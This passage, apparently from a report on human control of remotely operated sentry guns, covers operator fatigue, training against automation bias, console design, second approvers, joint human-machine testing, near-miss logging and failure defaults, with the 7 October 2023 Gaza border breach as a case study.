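An operator can spend eight hours in bed and get up nearly as tired as before if their sleep keeps being interrupted. In a 1987 experiment by Bonnet, described by Belenky and colleagues, a tone sounded every two or three minutes through the night and grew louder until the sleeper responded. Some people had to wake fully and speak, while others only had to shift position. For a third group, a change in the brain's electrical activity was enough, without any movement or speech.

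All three groups slept for close to the normal total time, but the next day they were about as impaired as if the sleep had done them no good.

Belenky's group had heard the same complaint from Army commanders, who felt no better after a four-hour nap. When asked where they had slept, the commanders usually said in a corner of the operations centre, where people talked and radios crackled all night. The researchers suspected that the noise kept disturbing the commanders' brains without waking them, although nobody had recorded this happening.

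A bunk behind the control room of a sentry post is exposed to noise from a generator, alert tones and perhaps gunfire. Walter Reed Army Institute of Research's *Sleep Dispatch* recommends dark quarters away from military operations, with earplugs or a loud fan. The Naval Postgraduate School also recommends that ships drop the morning wake-up call and limit loudspeaker announcements while people sleep. Off-duty operators who sleep farther away take longer to reach the post when something happens.

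Naps are a stopgap for soldiers who get less than six hours of sleep, and the Army manual tells leaders to plan short ones for them. The 11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade went further and ordered soldiers on staff duty to sleep at least four hours during the shift, according to Task & Purpose's *11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade tells soldiers on staff duty*. At a sentry post, someone else must take over the screen before the nap, and the sleeper needs a few minutes afterwards to shake off grogginess. To reduce that grogginess, Walter Reed Army Institute of Research's *Warfighter Fatigue Management Card* suggests drinking coffee immediately before a short nap. It also suggests avoiding caffeine in the six hours before the main sleep.

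This advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but the institute's leaflets are promotional, and some of their figures need care. One claims that after a three-day exercise with little sleep, soldiers' ability to identify and shoot the enemy "decreased by 220%", which is impossible because an ability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. It also reports that soldiers shot 164 percent more often at things that did not exist. That is possible, and would be alarming at a fence, but the leaflet does not give the number of soldiers or shots.

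### Letting the machine fail in training

Operators also need to learn to doubt the system's labels, which rest does not teach them. Training usually relies on a warning, but the Berlin spacecraft experiments suggest that a warning alone achieves little. At the end, nine of the 44 students who had only been warned accepted the automated aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had also seen it fail.

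A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so on its own it is suggestive. It agrees with a 2008 study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey in which, as Manzey and colleagues report, people who had never experienced a failure in training had a stronger tendency to skip the check. In that study, 21 percent of people followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75 percent in a companion study by some of the same researchers. Because two similar experiments gave such different results, neither is a sound basis for predicting an error rate for soldiers.

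To train sentry operators, an instructor would need to stage at least two failures. In one, the software labels a colleague carrying a spade as an "armed person", and the trainee learns of the mistake only after approving or refusing. In the other, the software gives no alert while someone crawls along a ditch. Training with false labels alone would prepare operators for commission errors (acting on a wrong label) but not for omission errors (missing a threat the software didn't flag).

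Such training reduces trust somewhat, and an operator who has just seen the software fail might reject a good alert. The harm should be smaller if the trainee also learns the conditions in which the software fails. Hawley argues for trust that is built through experience and specific to the situation. For example, an operator might learn to rely on the classifier for vehicles by day but distrust it for people carrying things at dusk.

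Hawley thinks crews need far more than a couple of staged failures and should work through "tough cases" over a long period, each one extending their skill and their understanding of how the system reaches its answers. A crew that has only memorised procedures becomes as brittle as the software. The Army added the 2003 incidents to its Patriot training, but Hawley describes most of the changes as additions to an old curriculum.

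Expert crews need months of practice, instructors who can invent hard cases, and enough time in the job to become good at it. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations where skill matters most are also the hardest to simulate. An army might reasonably decide that a sentry gun doesn't justify the expense. It should then give the operator a simpler job, with more time and fewer guns, because an untrained person can fire the gun as easily as an expert can.

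### The picture before the label

Most consoles show the software's label first, and the operator then looks for reasons to agree with it. A console can instead show the infrared and daylight pictures without a label when an alert sounds, and reveal the label only after the operator has recorded what the figure is and what it is carrying. The operator may answer "cannot tell". If the operator and the software disagree, the operator challenges the figure or asks for another view.

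The cadets and civilians who identified aircraft gave their own answers before seeing the advice, and the cadets in particular seldom abandoned a correct one. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much this order helped. The stronger argument for answering first comes from the students who opened every reading but took nothing in, because a person who must write down what a gauge shows has to read it.

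A weaker version of this safeguard requires the operator to open the camera view before approving. In the first spacecraft experiment, such a rule could have helped at most seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, because the other 11 had already opened all the information they needed.

Asking for an answer takes perhaps half a minute per alert, or five minutes a night at the invented post with ten alerts. A ten-second countdown is too short for this, which is one more reason not to use a countdown against people. Operators may also learn to click the same answer every time, so somebody has to compare their answers with the recordings now and then.

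Whatever the layout, hiding the label cannot fully conceal the software's judgement, because an alert appears only when the software has found something. The console could mix in a few unflagged movements each night, so that an unlabelled picture is no longer a hint. This would be nearly useless as a search for missed intruders, since twenty clips out of 1,000 movements cover only 2 percent, and the software at that post misses an intruder only once in about 1,000 nights.

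Operators can easily misread a number showing how certain the software is. If engineers tuned the invented post's classifier on pictures of which half showed armed people, a person flagged in those pictures had a 99 percent chance of being armed, and the screen may display that number. At the fence, where far fewer people are armed, the chance is about 1 percent. An operator who sees "99%" next to a shepherd can't tell that the number applies only to the tuning pictures.

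Displaying the true 1 percent, however, encourages the operator to dismiss the alert. Breaking the verdict into parts may be more useful, because the operator then knows what to look for. The display could read "person: almost certain; long object: likely; weapon: unclear; hands: not visible."

Explanations of the software's labels need the same caution. If the software labels someone "armed" and outlines a stick to explain why, the operator learns where the classifier found its evidence, but not whether the object is a rifle. Because the outline comes from the same picture and program as the label, it could make a wrong label more persuasive if the operator mistakes it for a second piece of evidence.

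### Test figures on a live screen

Airport security scanners sometimes insert an image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag to see whether the screener notices. The NORAD researchers did something similar with simulated aircraft, though to measure the operators rather than keep them alert. A sentry post could likewise insert figures into its video.

Armed test figures help by changing what the operator expects. At the invented post, ten nights bring about 101 alerts and one armed intruder. With two test figures added each night, the operator sees about 121 alerts, of which 21 show an armed figure, or about one in six instead of one in a hundred. The operator also learns at once whether each answer to a test was right. This kind of feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, and operators guarding a quiet fence almost never get it otherwise. Some test figures should appear without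 an alert, so that the operator has a reason to keep looking at the raw video.

Fake targets are more dangerous on a weapon than in baggage screening, where a screener who mistakes a real image for a test only opens a suitcase. The operator of a weapon will soon work out that 20 of every 21 armed figures are fake, and may then mistake a real person for another test and approve the shot in order to pass.

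Four rules would reduce the danger:

1. The test figure exists only on the operator's display. The tracker and the gun receive the unaltered video, so the gun never aims at the place where a fake figure seems to stand.
2. A physical switch cuts the firing circuit before the figure appears and stays open until the test is over. Nobody should have to remember which state the gun is in, which is how Hawley explains the loss of the F/A-18.
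3. The test ends when the operator has identified the figure, before anyone can request or approve fire. No operator ever practises approving a shot on the live console.
4. Many of the figures are harmless: a farmer, a child, a soldier from the post's own patrol. In the room-clearing experiment, students shot far more friends when nearly everyone they met was an enemy, and a diet of armed test figures could build the same habit.

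The third rule matters most because it keeps an operator from ever firing on the grounds that "this may be a test". The remaining drawback is that the gun cannot shoot during a test. Two 30-second tests disable it for one minute a night, which is tolerable where an intruder needs twelve minutes to cross the open ground but much less so where someone can run from cover. Any real movement near the fence should cancel the test.

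### What a second person adds

Requiring two people to approve a shot seems to multiply the protection. If each of them catches 80 percent of wrong labels, each misses 20 in 100, and two independent checkers would both miss only four:

*0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04*

They are rarely independent. Suppose that 15 of those 20 misses happen because the picture itself is misleading, so that anyone who looks at it sees a rifle. The other five are personal slips, spread over the 85 labels whose pictures are clear. A second person looking at the same screen repeats all 15 errors and catches nearly all the slips:

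*15 + 85 × (5/85)² ≈ 15.3*

In an invented example, a second signature reduces the misses from 20 to about 15. The benefit is similarly limited whenever both people share the main source of error. Seeing the same label or hearing the first person's opinion limits it further.

The second person is much more useful when the two work from different evidence. One looks at the figure on camera. The other sees neither the picture nor the system's label, but keeps the map of patrols, the list of farmers permitted to be there and the log of camera faults, and judges whether the figure could be someone they already know about. They compare answers only after both have given one. This also makes a named person responsible for the map, which a tired operator working alone may neglect.

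The Walter Reed leaflet advises tired soldiers to do critical tasks twice when only one person is available. Repeating a task may catch a slip, but it will not catch a misleading picture, because the same person looks at it again.

Adding a second approver doubles the hours of duty. Without more people, the six operators who worked four hours a day would now work eight, and they may sleep less. The second person could instead sleep on call, but if every alert wakes them, ten alerts a night will break up their sleep much as Bonnet's tones did, though less often. The post should wake them only for a request to fire, and early enough for them to become fully alert.

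### Monitoring the operator

Cameras and wristbands might detect an operator's fatigue before the operator notices it. In the four-drone study, students' eye closure, blinking and gaze patterns changed as the session wore on, and a formula combining several of these measures predicted how engaged the students said they felt. A student who feels engaged may still misjudge tanks, so a post could not yet use such a formula to decide whose approval to accept.

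Reaction tests have a similar weakness. Belenky and colleagues describe trainees at the US Army's Ranger School, where one class averaged 3.2 hours of sleep a night for 58 days. Many trainees fell into a state the Rangers call "droning", in which they could walk and answer a challenge but struggled to grasp their situation. An operator in that state might still pass a radio check and press a key promptly when a light comes on.

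Predicting fatigue before the watch is more promising, because the commander can still change the roster. The Walter Reed institute helped develop 2B-Alert, an app that estimates a person's alertness from their recent sleep and caffeine. It adjusts the estimate to the individual using short reaction tests on a phone. Its developers built it on laboratory sleep studies, and it was still in beta testing when the leaflet came out.

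Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *Building Safer Drone Operations*, an article for the commercial drone trade, describe a November 2025 study of "dynamic function allocation", in which a system estimates how tired the operator is and how hazardous the flight has become. It takes over more of the routine monitoring when the operator is tired and hands control back when the operator is fresh and the situation is complex. They mention no trial with working crews. Sleep tracking has been tried outside the laboratory. GAO counted 48 military research projects involving wearable devices between 2017 and 2023, and the Navy ran two pilot programmes that monitored sailors' fatigue in real time. By September 2023 the Navy had not paid to expand them, according to GAO.

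Letting the software take over tracking may help a sentry operator who is short of sleep, but it could worsen the boredom of one with passive fatigue, who already has too little to do. The bored operator needs a task back, such as steering a camera by hand for ten minutes. Drooping eyelids look much the same in both cases, so the system would also need a record of how long the operator had slept.

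The task of approving fire must never pass from the operator to the machine. A system that responds to fatigue by reducing the operator's tasks would sooner or later switch the gun from approval mode to veto mode, when the operator is least able to use a veto. Fatigue readings should instead go to the commander, who can send a replacement. Where no replacement exists, the post needs a plan for switching the gun to a safe state. Operators also need to know that the data will not end their careers, or they will find ways to defeat the sensor.

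### One night watch, hour by hour

A hypothetical post can fill only three crews, so its night watch lasts eight hours, from 22:00 to 06:00. Two operators, Amir and Dana, share this watch. The gun is in approval mode, and only the commander can change the mode. To staff two seats for three watches a day, with everyone working five days a week, the post needs nine operators (3 × 2 × 7 ÷ 5 = 8.4, rounded up).

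| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 07:30 to 13:30 | Both sleep in quarters well away from the post |
| 19:00 to 20:30 | A nap brings the total to 7.5 hours |
| 21:45 | The evening crew hands over camera faults, patrol routes and permits, and Dana reads them back |
| 22:00 | Coffee and bright light. Amir takes the screen and Dana takes the map, and they swap every half hour |
| 23:20 | A test figure with a spade appears and the firing circuit is cut. Amir answers "person, tool", and the screen tells him he was right |
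| 01:00 | Each in turn drinks coffee and naps for 15 minutes in another room while the duty sergeant takes the empty seat |
| 03:00 | At the body's low point, both read the radio log aloud and correct the map |
| 03:40 | A second test figure crawls along the ditch, with no alert |
| 05:45 | Handover to the morning crew, including every alert that the software got wrong |
| 06:00 | Dark glasses on the way to bed, and no more coffee |

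An alert sounds at 04:10. The screen shows a warm figure at 700 metres, with no label. Amir looks at it for half a minute and records "person, rifle". The software's label, "armed person", then appears. It matches Amir's entry, and both are correct.

Dana, who has the map, has not seen the picture or the label. At three o'clock, while reading the log aloud, she moved the marker for a patrol that had changed its route. The marker is now 700 metres out. She radios the patrol leader and asks him to raise his left arm, and the figure on Amir's screen does so.

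## How can the operator and the weapon be tested together?

In the alert at 04:10, the software and Amir both correctly identified the rifle, but only Dana's map showed that the man might belong to the post's own patrol. If engineers had tested the classifier on that picture and psychologists had tested Amir on it, both would have passed. Only a test of the whole post, including the map, the radio and the late hour, would have revealed the danger.

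### Two numbers that depend on each other

How often a post approves fire at someone harmless depends on the machine and the operator together:

*wrongful approvals a night = false alerts a night × chance that the operator approves each one*

The invented post gets about ten false alerts a night. If the operator approves 1 percent of them, that makes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 wrongful approvals a night, or one every ten nights on average.

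The seller of that system could truthfully call it 99.99 percent safe, because its sensors pick up 1,000 movements a night and only about one in 10,000 ends in a wrongful approval. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that a weapon with a verified 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces could cause hundreds of such accidents in a major campaign with as many encounters as Patriot batteries had in 2003. Policymakers might reasonably think such a weapon fairly safe if they saw only the test result.

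| False alerts a night | Share the operator approves | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 every 10 nights |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 every 100 nights |
| 1 | 1% | 1 every 100 nights |
| 1 | 10% | 1 every 10 nights |
| 1 | 20% | 1 every 5 nights |

Suppose the army buys a better classifier, and its engineers find that it raises only one false alert a night. Another team has already found that operators approve 1 percent of false alerts, but it tested them with the old classifier, which nobody trusted. Multiplying the two results predicts one wrongful approval every 100 nights. If operators trust the new classifier more and approve 10 percent of its false alerts, there will be one every 10 nights, and the post will be no safer than before. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because a larger share of the new classifier's alerts are real. The 10 percent figure is an assumption, chosen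 because the whole benefit of the new classifier disappears at that rate.

A better machine can also disappoint when the operator's habits stay the same. Say that nine of the ten false alerts are deer or blowing plastic, and the operator approves one in 1,000 of those. The tenth is a person carrying a tool, and the operator approves 9.1 percent of those:

*9 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.091 = 0.1*

An update that stops the system from flagging any deer or plastic cuts false alerts by 90 percent but wrongful approvals by only 9 percent, because the operator was already catching nearly all of those mistakes. CNAS (2025), which also published Scharre's study, says more generally that technical measures of a system may not directly reflect how it performs in operation.

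Likewise, the number of intruders that both the software and the operator miss is the number the software misses multiplied by the chance that the operator misses them too. A joint test therefore also needs to include people the software does not flag.

### How many trials are enough?

Expert opinion is a poor way to find the operator's error rate, because a gun's maker or a proud commander could be as wrong about a crew as NASA's managers were about the space shuttle. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

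Counting errors is more reliable, but it takes many trials. Suppose an army wants to show with 95 percent confidence that operators approve fewer than 1 percent of wrong alerts. The test must be long enough that operators with a true rate of 1 percent would get through it without an error less than one time in twenty:

*0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495*

That takes 299 independent trials without one wrongful approval, or 473 if the operators make one error. Even after 299 trials without an error, operators at the invented post could still make nearly one wrongful approval every ten nights. Showing that they wrongly approve fewer than one of the post's 3,650 false alerts a year would take about 11,000 trials without an error.

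The 299 false alerts that the post produces in a month don't make the test easy, because most of them show deer and they all go to the same few operators. If one operator in ten approves 10 percent of wrong alerts and the other nine never approve any, the average is 1 percent, but a test with three operators has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of including none of the careless ones. Those three would then score perfectly however many alerts they saw.

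### The first failure works only once

An operator who has caught a planted software mistake will probably check the next alert more carefully, as the Berlin students did. Each operator can therefore be tested only once on how they respond the first time a trusted machine is wrong.

The 299 trials then require 299 people. With nine operators to a post, that is all the operators at 33 posts plus two more. A test with fewer people would support a weaker claim.

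| People who each meet one first failure, with nobody approving it | With 95% confidence, the approval rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 9 (the whole invented post) | 28% |
| 14 | 20% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A small test is much better for finding out that a system is bad than for certifying that it is good. If one operator in five would approve the first convincing wrong label, the chance that all 29 operators in a test would refuse it is less than 1 in 500. Several of the Berlin experiments had error rates of one in five or worse, so a test of that size is well worth running.

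Testers can reuse people to some extent, because trust in a machine can recover, and an operator who has learned to expect false labels may still be unprepared for a frozen picture. But the first crew to meet the planted failure will describe it to the next one. Inserting test figures on a post's live screen provides plenty of trials but has a similar limit, because the operators know that such figures exist.

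### A five-night test

A realistic test could use a replica post with working cameras and software and a gun that cannot fire. The test should be completely separate from any live system. In 1979, according to Scharre, a training tape left in a NORAD computer led officers to believe at first that a Soviet attack had begun.

In this hypothetical test design, 40 two-person crews each stand five watches, from 22:00 to 06:00. During the day, they sleep wherever their army would have them sleep in real operations.

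1. For the first four nights, almost nothing happens. The crew gets about ten false alerts a night and very few armed intruders, as at a real post, and forms its own opinion of the software. An afternoon with twenty staged attacks would test people who expect an attack.
2. On the fifth night, after four o'clock, fog or dirt spoils one of the cameras and an alert sounds. Nobody has announced a test event.
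3. For thirty crews, the software has labelled a harmless person or a friendly soldier "armed intruder". For the other ten, the label is right. Without those ten, a crew that refused everything would look perfect.
4. On the same night, somebody crawls along the ditch and the software gives no alert. Half the crews meet this failure before the false label and half after it, because either one may change how a crew handles the other.

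Testers can base their scenarios on real mistakes. Larry Lewis's study for CNA (2018) found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. A test of an armed sentry system should include people like these, as well as a patrol that has changed its route.

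The testers should record which camera views each crew opened and for how long, whether it consulted the patrol map, and whether it challenged the figure. They should also ask the crew what the figure was carrying before revealing the answer. If a crew correctly held fire but never opened the camera picture, it was right by luck. If it checked everything and still mistook the object for a rifle, it may need a better camera more than reminders to be vigilant.

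Other crews should work the same watch without the software, or use the software by day after a good night's sleep. Otherwise the test can show that crews made mistakes, but not whether the software or the time of day contributed to them.

Even without those comparison crews, the test occupies one replica post for 200 nights. If all thirty crews reject the false label, the army can conclude only that fewer than about one crew in ten would approve it. That is a lot of testing for a modest conclusion, but the result applies to the people and the weapon the army intends to use.

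### What the US military asks testers to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which judge whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise when the system behaves unexpectedly and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. The manual also requires test data that the developers have never seen.

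These are the right subjects for an armed sentry system, but the manual does not specify how many operators there should be, how long a watch should last or what rate of wrongful approvals is acceptable.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises on earlier tests during development, says current metrics rely on single-use test cases that do not account for people and machines working as partners. It also warns that questionnaires are not enough, and that reaction time and accuracy may fail to capture how a person performs in a complex system. For the machine, the guidebook recommends "failure path testing", in which testers feed in bad inputs or cut a network link to see what happens. A joint test could do the same with a crew at the console that has not been warned.

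C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, shows why the crew needs to be in the test. Its software marks a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre presents these overlapping checks as a good design. But the operator provides a second check only if they still look for aircraft after months in which the software has found every one, and testing the software alone cannot establish whether they do.

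The sensors in South Korea's early border trial reportedly missed people, but that result does not measure how well the operators judged the alerts they did receive.

### Fear, and an enemy who learns

At a replica post, testers can add noise, sleep loss and a commander demanding an answer, but they cannot make the operator believe that the person at the fence has come to kill them, because the operator knows that nobody is going to die.

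It is also unclear whether fear would make the results better or worse. The crew of the Vincennes misidentified an airliner during a fight. In September 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War, a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. A score from a calm simulator might not have predicted either response.

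Enemies also learn how the weapon and its crew react. Scharre calls exploiting a machine's predictable reactions "behavioral hacking", and a crew's habits can be exploited in the same way. An attacker could drive goats at the fence every night until the operators stopped looking, then send a man in behind the goats. A test written months earlier can miss such a tactic because it includes only the ones its planners thought of.

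Both objections are sound, but they mainly weaken the evidence from a passed test. Crews who don't open the second camera or misunderstand what a switch does when they are calm are unlikely to do better when they are afraid. An army can therefore act on a failed test with some confidence and treat a passed one as provisional. Testers can also provide the adaptive enemy that Directive 3000.09 calls for by letting an opposing team watch the replica post for four nights and choose the trick for the fifth.

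Testing will still miss some failures. Scharre reports that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

### After a software update

Suppose an update cuts the false alerts at a post from ten a night to one, without adding a mode or moving a button. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools wherever feasible, and to run further tests on new or revised operating states. This update could pass the automated check and appear to need no further tests, even though it makes the machine seem more reliable and so may change how carefully the operator checks it.

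The Department of Defense's manual allows more scope for testing with people. It calls for testers to help evaluate any change in effectiveness caused by an update or by "drift" as conditions become less like the data the software learned from. The test plan determines whether operators take part again.

The car industry shows what happens when operators and machines aren't tested together. Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers receive new automated features over the air, sometimes with written notes but with no exam or certification. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its controls might not prevent misuse, the remedy was another software update, which added warnings, checks and a summary that drivers could choose not to read. By April 2024 the US road safety regulator had begun investigating whether that remedy worked. Soldiers are easier to train than car owners,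 but they would learn just as little from a few lines of release notes about where the new version fails.

The army can't recruit 299 fresh operators for every update, but it can run the old and new software on the same recorded nights and find the pictures that the two versions label differently. If the changes mostly involve deer, a small check with operators may be enough. If they involve people carrying things, the army needs new first-failure trials, because operators know the old version's weaknesses but have no experience with the new version's.

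The army should also install the update at a few posts first. A careless operator endangers one post, but the guns are identical, so a software flaw in the update can cause the same error at every post at once.

Going back to the old version also carries a risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried a baseline of trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. If sentry operators behave similarly, a crew whose gun returns to the old software may check it as lightly as they checked the new version.

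### Logs and near misses

Thirty posts with ten false alerts each per night produce about 110,000 false alerts a year. Each alert tests a real crew under real stakes, which a replica post cannot do. To use these alerts as evidence, the army needs to log for each one the label, the views the operator opened, the operator's answer, the hours since the operator last slept, the software version and the mode.

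Judging whether an operator decided correctly also requires knowing who the figure was, and often nobody finds out. A stranger who turns round and walks away may have been a farmer or a scout. A commander can therefore use the log more reliably to detect weaker checking than to detect wrong decisions. If operators opened the second camera for 90 percent of alerts before an update and for 60 percent afterwards, the commander has a reason to act before anyone is shot.

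Near misses provide a more direct warning. The 04:10 alert belongs in a register of near misses, although it would not appear in a register of accidents because nobody fired. If a second check stops nine out of ten wrongful approvals, a post will have nine near misses for every wrongful shot. At a rate of one wrongful shot every three years, that is about three near misses a year, which could reveal the problem before anyone is wrongly shot.

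The Patriot force had such warnings. Scharre writes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The day after the Tornado's crew died, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar without killing anyone. Lieutenant White died in his F/A-18 about a week later. Acting on the F-16 incident might not have saved him, because the causes may have differed, but the incident was a clear sign that aircraft and batteries were still a danger to each other.

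Near-miss reports help only if someone has to respond to them. Each report could go within a day to an officer outside the post who can change the roster, the settings or the software, and who must tell the crew what they did in response. Operators who expect punishment will not report near misses, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. If a crew regularly misjudges the test figures on its screen but has reported no near misses for a year, the commander should suspect that it is not reporting them.

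## What should happen when the weapon, the link or the operator fails?

A crew can report a near miss only if its console and link are working and someone is awake. If any of these conditions fails during an engagement, the gun follows the default its engineers and commander chose beforehand.

### Who is in danger under each default

The weapon can break down or misidentify a human figure, its link to the operator can drop, and the operator can be asleep, overloaded or out of the room. In each case, the gun can hold fire or continue automatically, or another operator or soldiers on site can take over. The table shows whom each choice endangers.

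| | Hold fire | Another operator takes over | Soldiers on site take over | Continue automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misjudges or breaks | people behind the fence, if the attack is real | a harmless person, if the second operator sees the same wrong label | the soldiers, and anyone they meet at close range in the dark | anyone in front of the gun |
| Link is lost | people behind the fence until it returns | people behind the fence, if both operators use the same link | the soldiers, who go out without the gun's cover | a farmer or a friendly patrol, because nobody can stop the gun |
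| Operator is asleep, overloaded or absent | people behind the fence until somebody notices | people at both fences, if the colleague already has a gun to watch | the soldiers, who may have no one to guide them | a farmer, because nobody is there to refuse the shot |

If the link drops, a gun in approval mode holds fire because it can't receive the operator's approval. Unless engineers have added a separate rule for lost links, a gun in veto mode finishes its countdown and shoots, because the operator can't send a veto.

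A misjudgement is the hardest failure to plan for, because a wrong label looks just like a right one. No default takes effect until a person or another sensor contradicts the label. A frozen picture can also go unnoticed, since an empty fence at night looks much the same in a live picture. A running clock added to the picture by the camera itself would show the operator whether the picture is live.

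Handing over to a colleague is most useful when the operator has fallen asleep. It does little to correct a wrong label if the colleague sees only the same picture, and it helps with a lost link only if the colleague has a separate connection. Soldiers on site can see the fence without the link, but this fallback requires stationing them there.

### The Gaza boundary on 7 October 2023

These defaults assume that the rest of the defence still works. On 7 October 2023, nearly all of Israel's defence against attacks from Gaza failed at once. Hamas-led fighters attacked at 6:29 a.m., killed about 1,200 people and took 251 captive, according to Middle East Eye's *Israeli army concludes Hamas defeated it on 7 October*.

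The boundary had sensors, cameras and the remotely operated Roeh-Yoreh towers. The guns were meant to repel an attack and, in theory, to reduce the number of soldiers the border needed, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024) in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation. They add that even if the border technology had worked, it would have given only several minutes' warning.

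Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reported a month later that the attackers disabled towers and cameras early in the assault. Three observation balloons that provided a second layer of surveillance had stopped working some weeks before, and repairs were not due until after the holidays. But the attackers did not disable every gun. Ynet's *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists* describes a lookout who used a remotely controlled heavy machine gun to kill gunmen fleeing towards Gaza in a stolen Humvee.

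Few soldiers stood behind the towers. Middle East Eye cites reports, based on Israeli security sources, that only 767 were stationed along the 59-kilometre barrier, about 13 per kilometre, and that they faced some 5,000 attackers. JNS's *Internal IDF probe* reports that only 90 of the 162 soldiers at the Nahal Oz base, half a mile from Gaza, had weapons that morning, and only 81 had trained for combat. One guard secured the perimeter. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that commanders had told tank crews they did not need to be on standby, and that the machine guns were locked away.

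The base fell in just under two hours. The attackers killed 53 soldiers there and kidnapped ten people, seven of them lookouts who watched the border on screens. A remotely operated gun normally keeps its operator out of danger, but these lookouts worked within reach of the attackers. A backup operator in the next chair can cover for one who falls asleep, but the post will have neither operator if it loses the building.

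### What the Israeli inquiries concluded

The Israeli army's main inquiries, published in February 2025, found that the border defences had created a false sense of security and that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops there, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army had expected a far smaller attack than the one that came. Its Southern Command had assumed a worst case of about 70 infiltrators at two places, while DW reports that planners had allowed for a ground invasion at up to eight points.

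This resembles complacency, but in the planning of the border rather than in an operator's checks. Hanauer and Connell, who rely heavily on press reports, write that lookouts repeatedly reported suspicious training near the fence and that their superiors ignored them. But Zitun reports that one of the army's inquiries found that nobody, even at the lowest level of intelligence, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. Both accounts could be partly true if the lookouts saw the preparations but could not know the date. If Hanauer and Connell are right, more alert operators would have changed little, because the failure came after they had reported what they saw.

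UA.News' *Israel begins upgrading barrier on Gaza border*, citing The Jerusalem Post, says General Staff inquiries found that the fence had done its intended job of marking the border, delaying infiltrators and signaling their presence. The Defense Ministry said it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach, according to The Jerusalem Post. In the same article, an unnamed senior officer puts the intended delay at 15 minutes.

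A 15-minute delay is useful if soldiers can arrive within 15 minutes. At Kibbutz Be'eri, residents fought almost alone for the first seven hours (The Times of Israel, *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*). The fence may have met its specification, but the defence as a whole failed because the army had removed the soldiers who were supposed to arrive during the delay. An army that cuts soldiers because it has automated their work can't also rely on them as the fallback.

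Funding partly explains this. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of an investigation by the broadcaster N12, the above-ground fence received 122 million shekels of an estimated 5 billion, and most of the rest went on defences against tunnels. Divisional commanders asked for better guns, but the army refused because of the cost. A former adviser on tunnel warfare proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and try to get through, but he doubts it took place.

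The army was investigating itself, so its findings call for some caution. A committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman spent five months reviewing 25 of the army's inquiries, according to Ynet, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then backed an external commission. But the army had little to gain from admitting that it had trusted the barrier too much, so that finding is fairly credible.

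### What Israel has built since

Some of the changes since then give soldiers a larger role. The Gaza barrier is getting stronger gates and protected passages that let troops cross quickly, according to UA.News. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins*, the ministry's director general described defence of the border with Jordan as a mission that "begins with a physical barrier and redeployment of IDF forces". CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* puts that barrier's planned cost at about 5.5 billion shekels and the length of its first phase at roughly 80 kilometres.

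Other measures protect equipment and positions. In November 2026, *IDF begins installing anti-drone nets to protect border positions from explosive UAVs* (David Israel, 2026) reported a trial of protective nets at three posts along the Gaza border. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israel has also confirmed building a barrier inside Gaza, near the yellow line.

The arms industry is offering more automation. In January 2026 Israel Aerospace Industries presented a border system of armed drones, sensors and ground robots under a small team of operators. The company says it learned from the failures of 7 October, and CTech reports a demonstration to army commanders but no order. An enthusiastic Hebrew article from i24NEWS, *מכ"ם במקום מצלמה, רשת במקום גדר*, describes a commander running a whole sector from a tablet, with machines that move by themselves and a system that prompts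 the operator to press a button to approve fire.

Mobile weapons avoid some of a fixed tower's weaknesses, and the button keeps the system in approval mode. But an operator with many weapons in one sector may get several requests at once. Neither article explains what an armed drone does if it loses contact with the tablet.

### What a human takeover needs

Having a human take over may not be a safe fallback. When the Berlin students lost their most automated aid at night, they were slower to identify faults than by day, even though they had practised by hand within the previous few hours. A sentry operator may not have practised by hand for months.

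If the picture freezes at the hypothetical post just as someone starts walking in from a kilometre away, that person will reach the fence in about twelve minutes.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The operator notices that the picture has frozen | 1 minute |
| The operator tries to steer the camera by hand and fails | 2 minutes |
| The operator wakes the sergeant and explains where the figure was | 1½ minutes |
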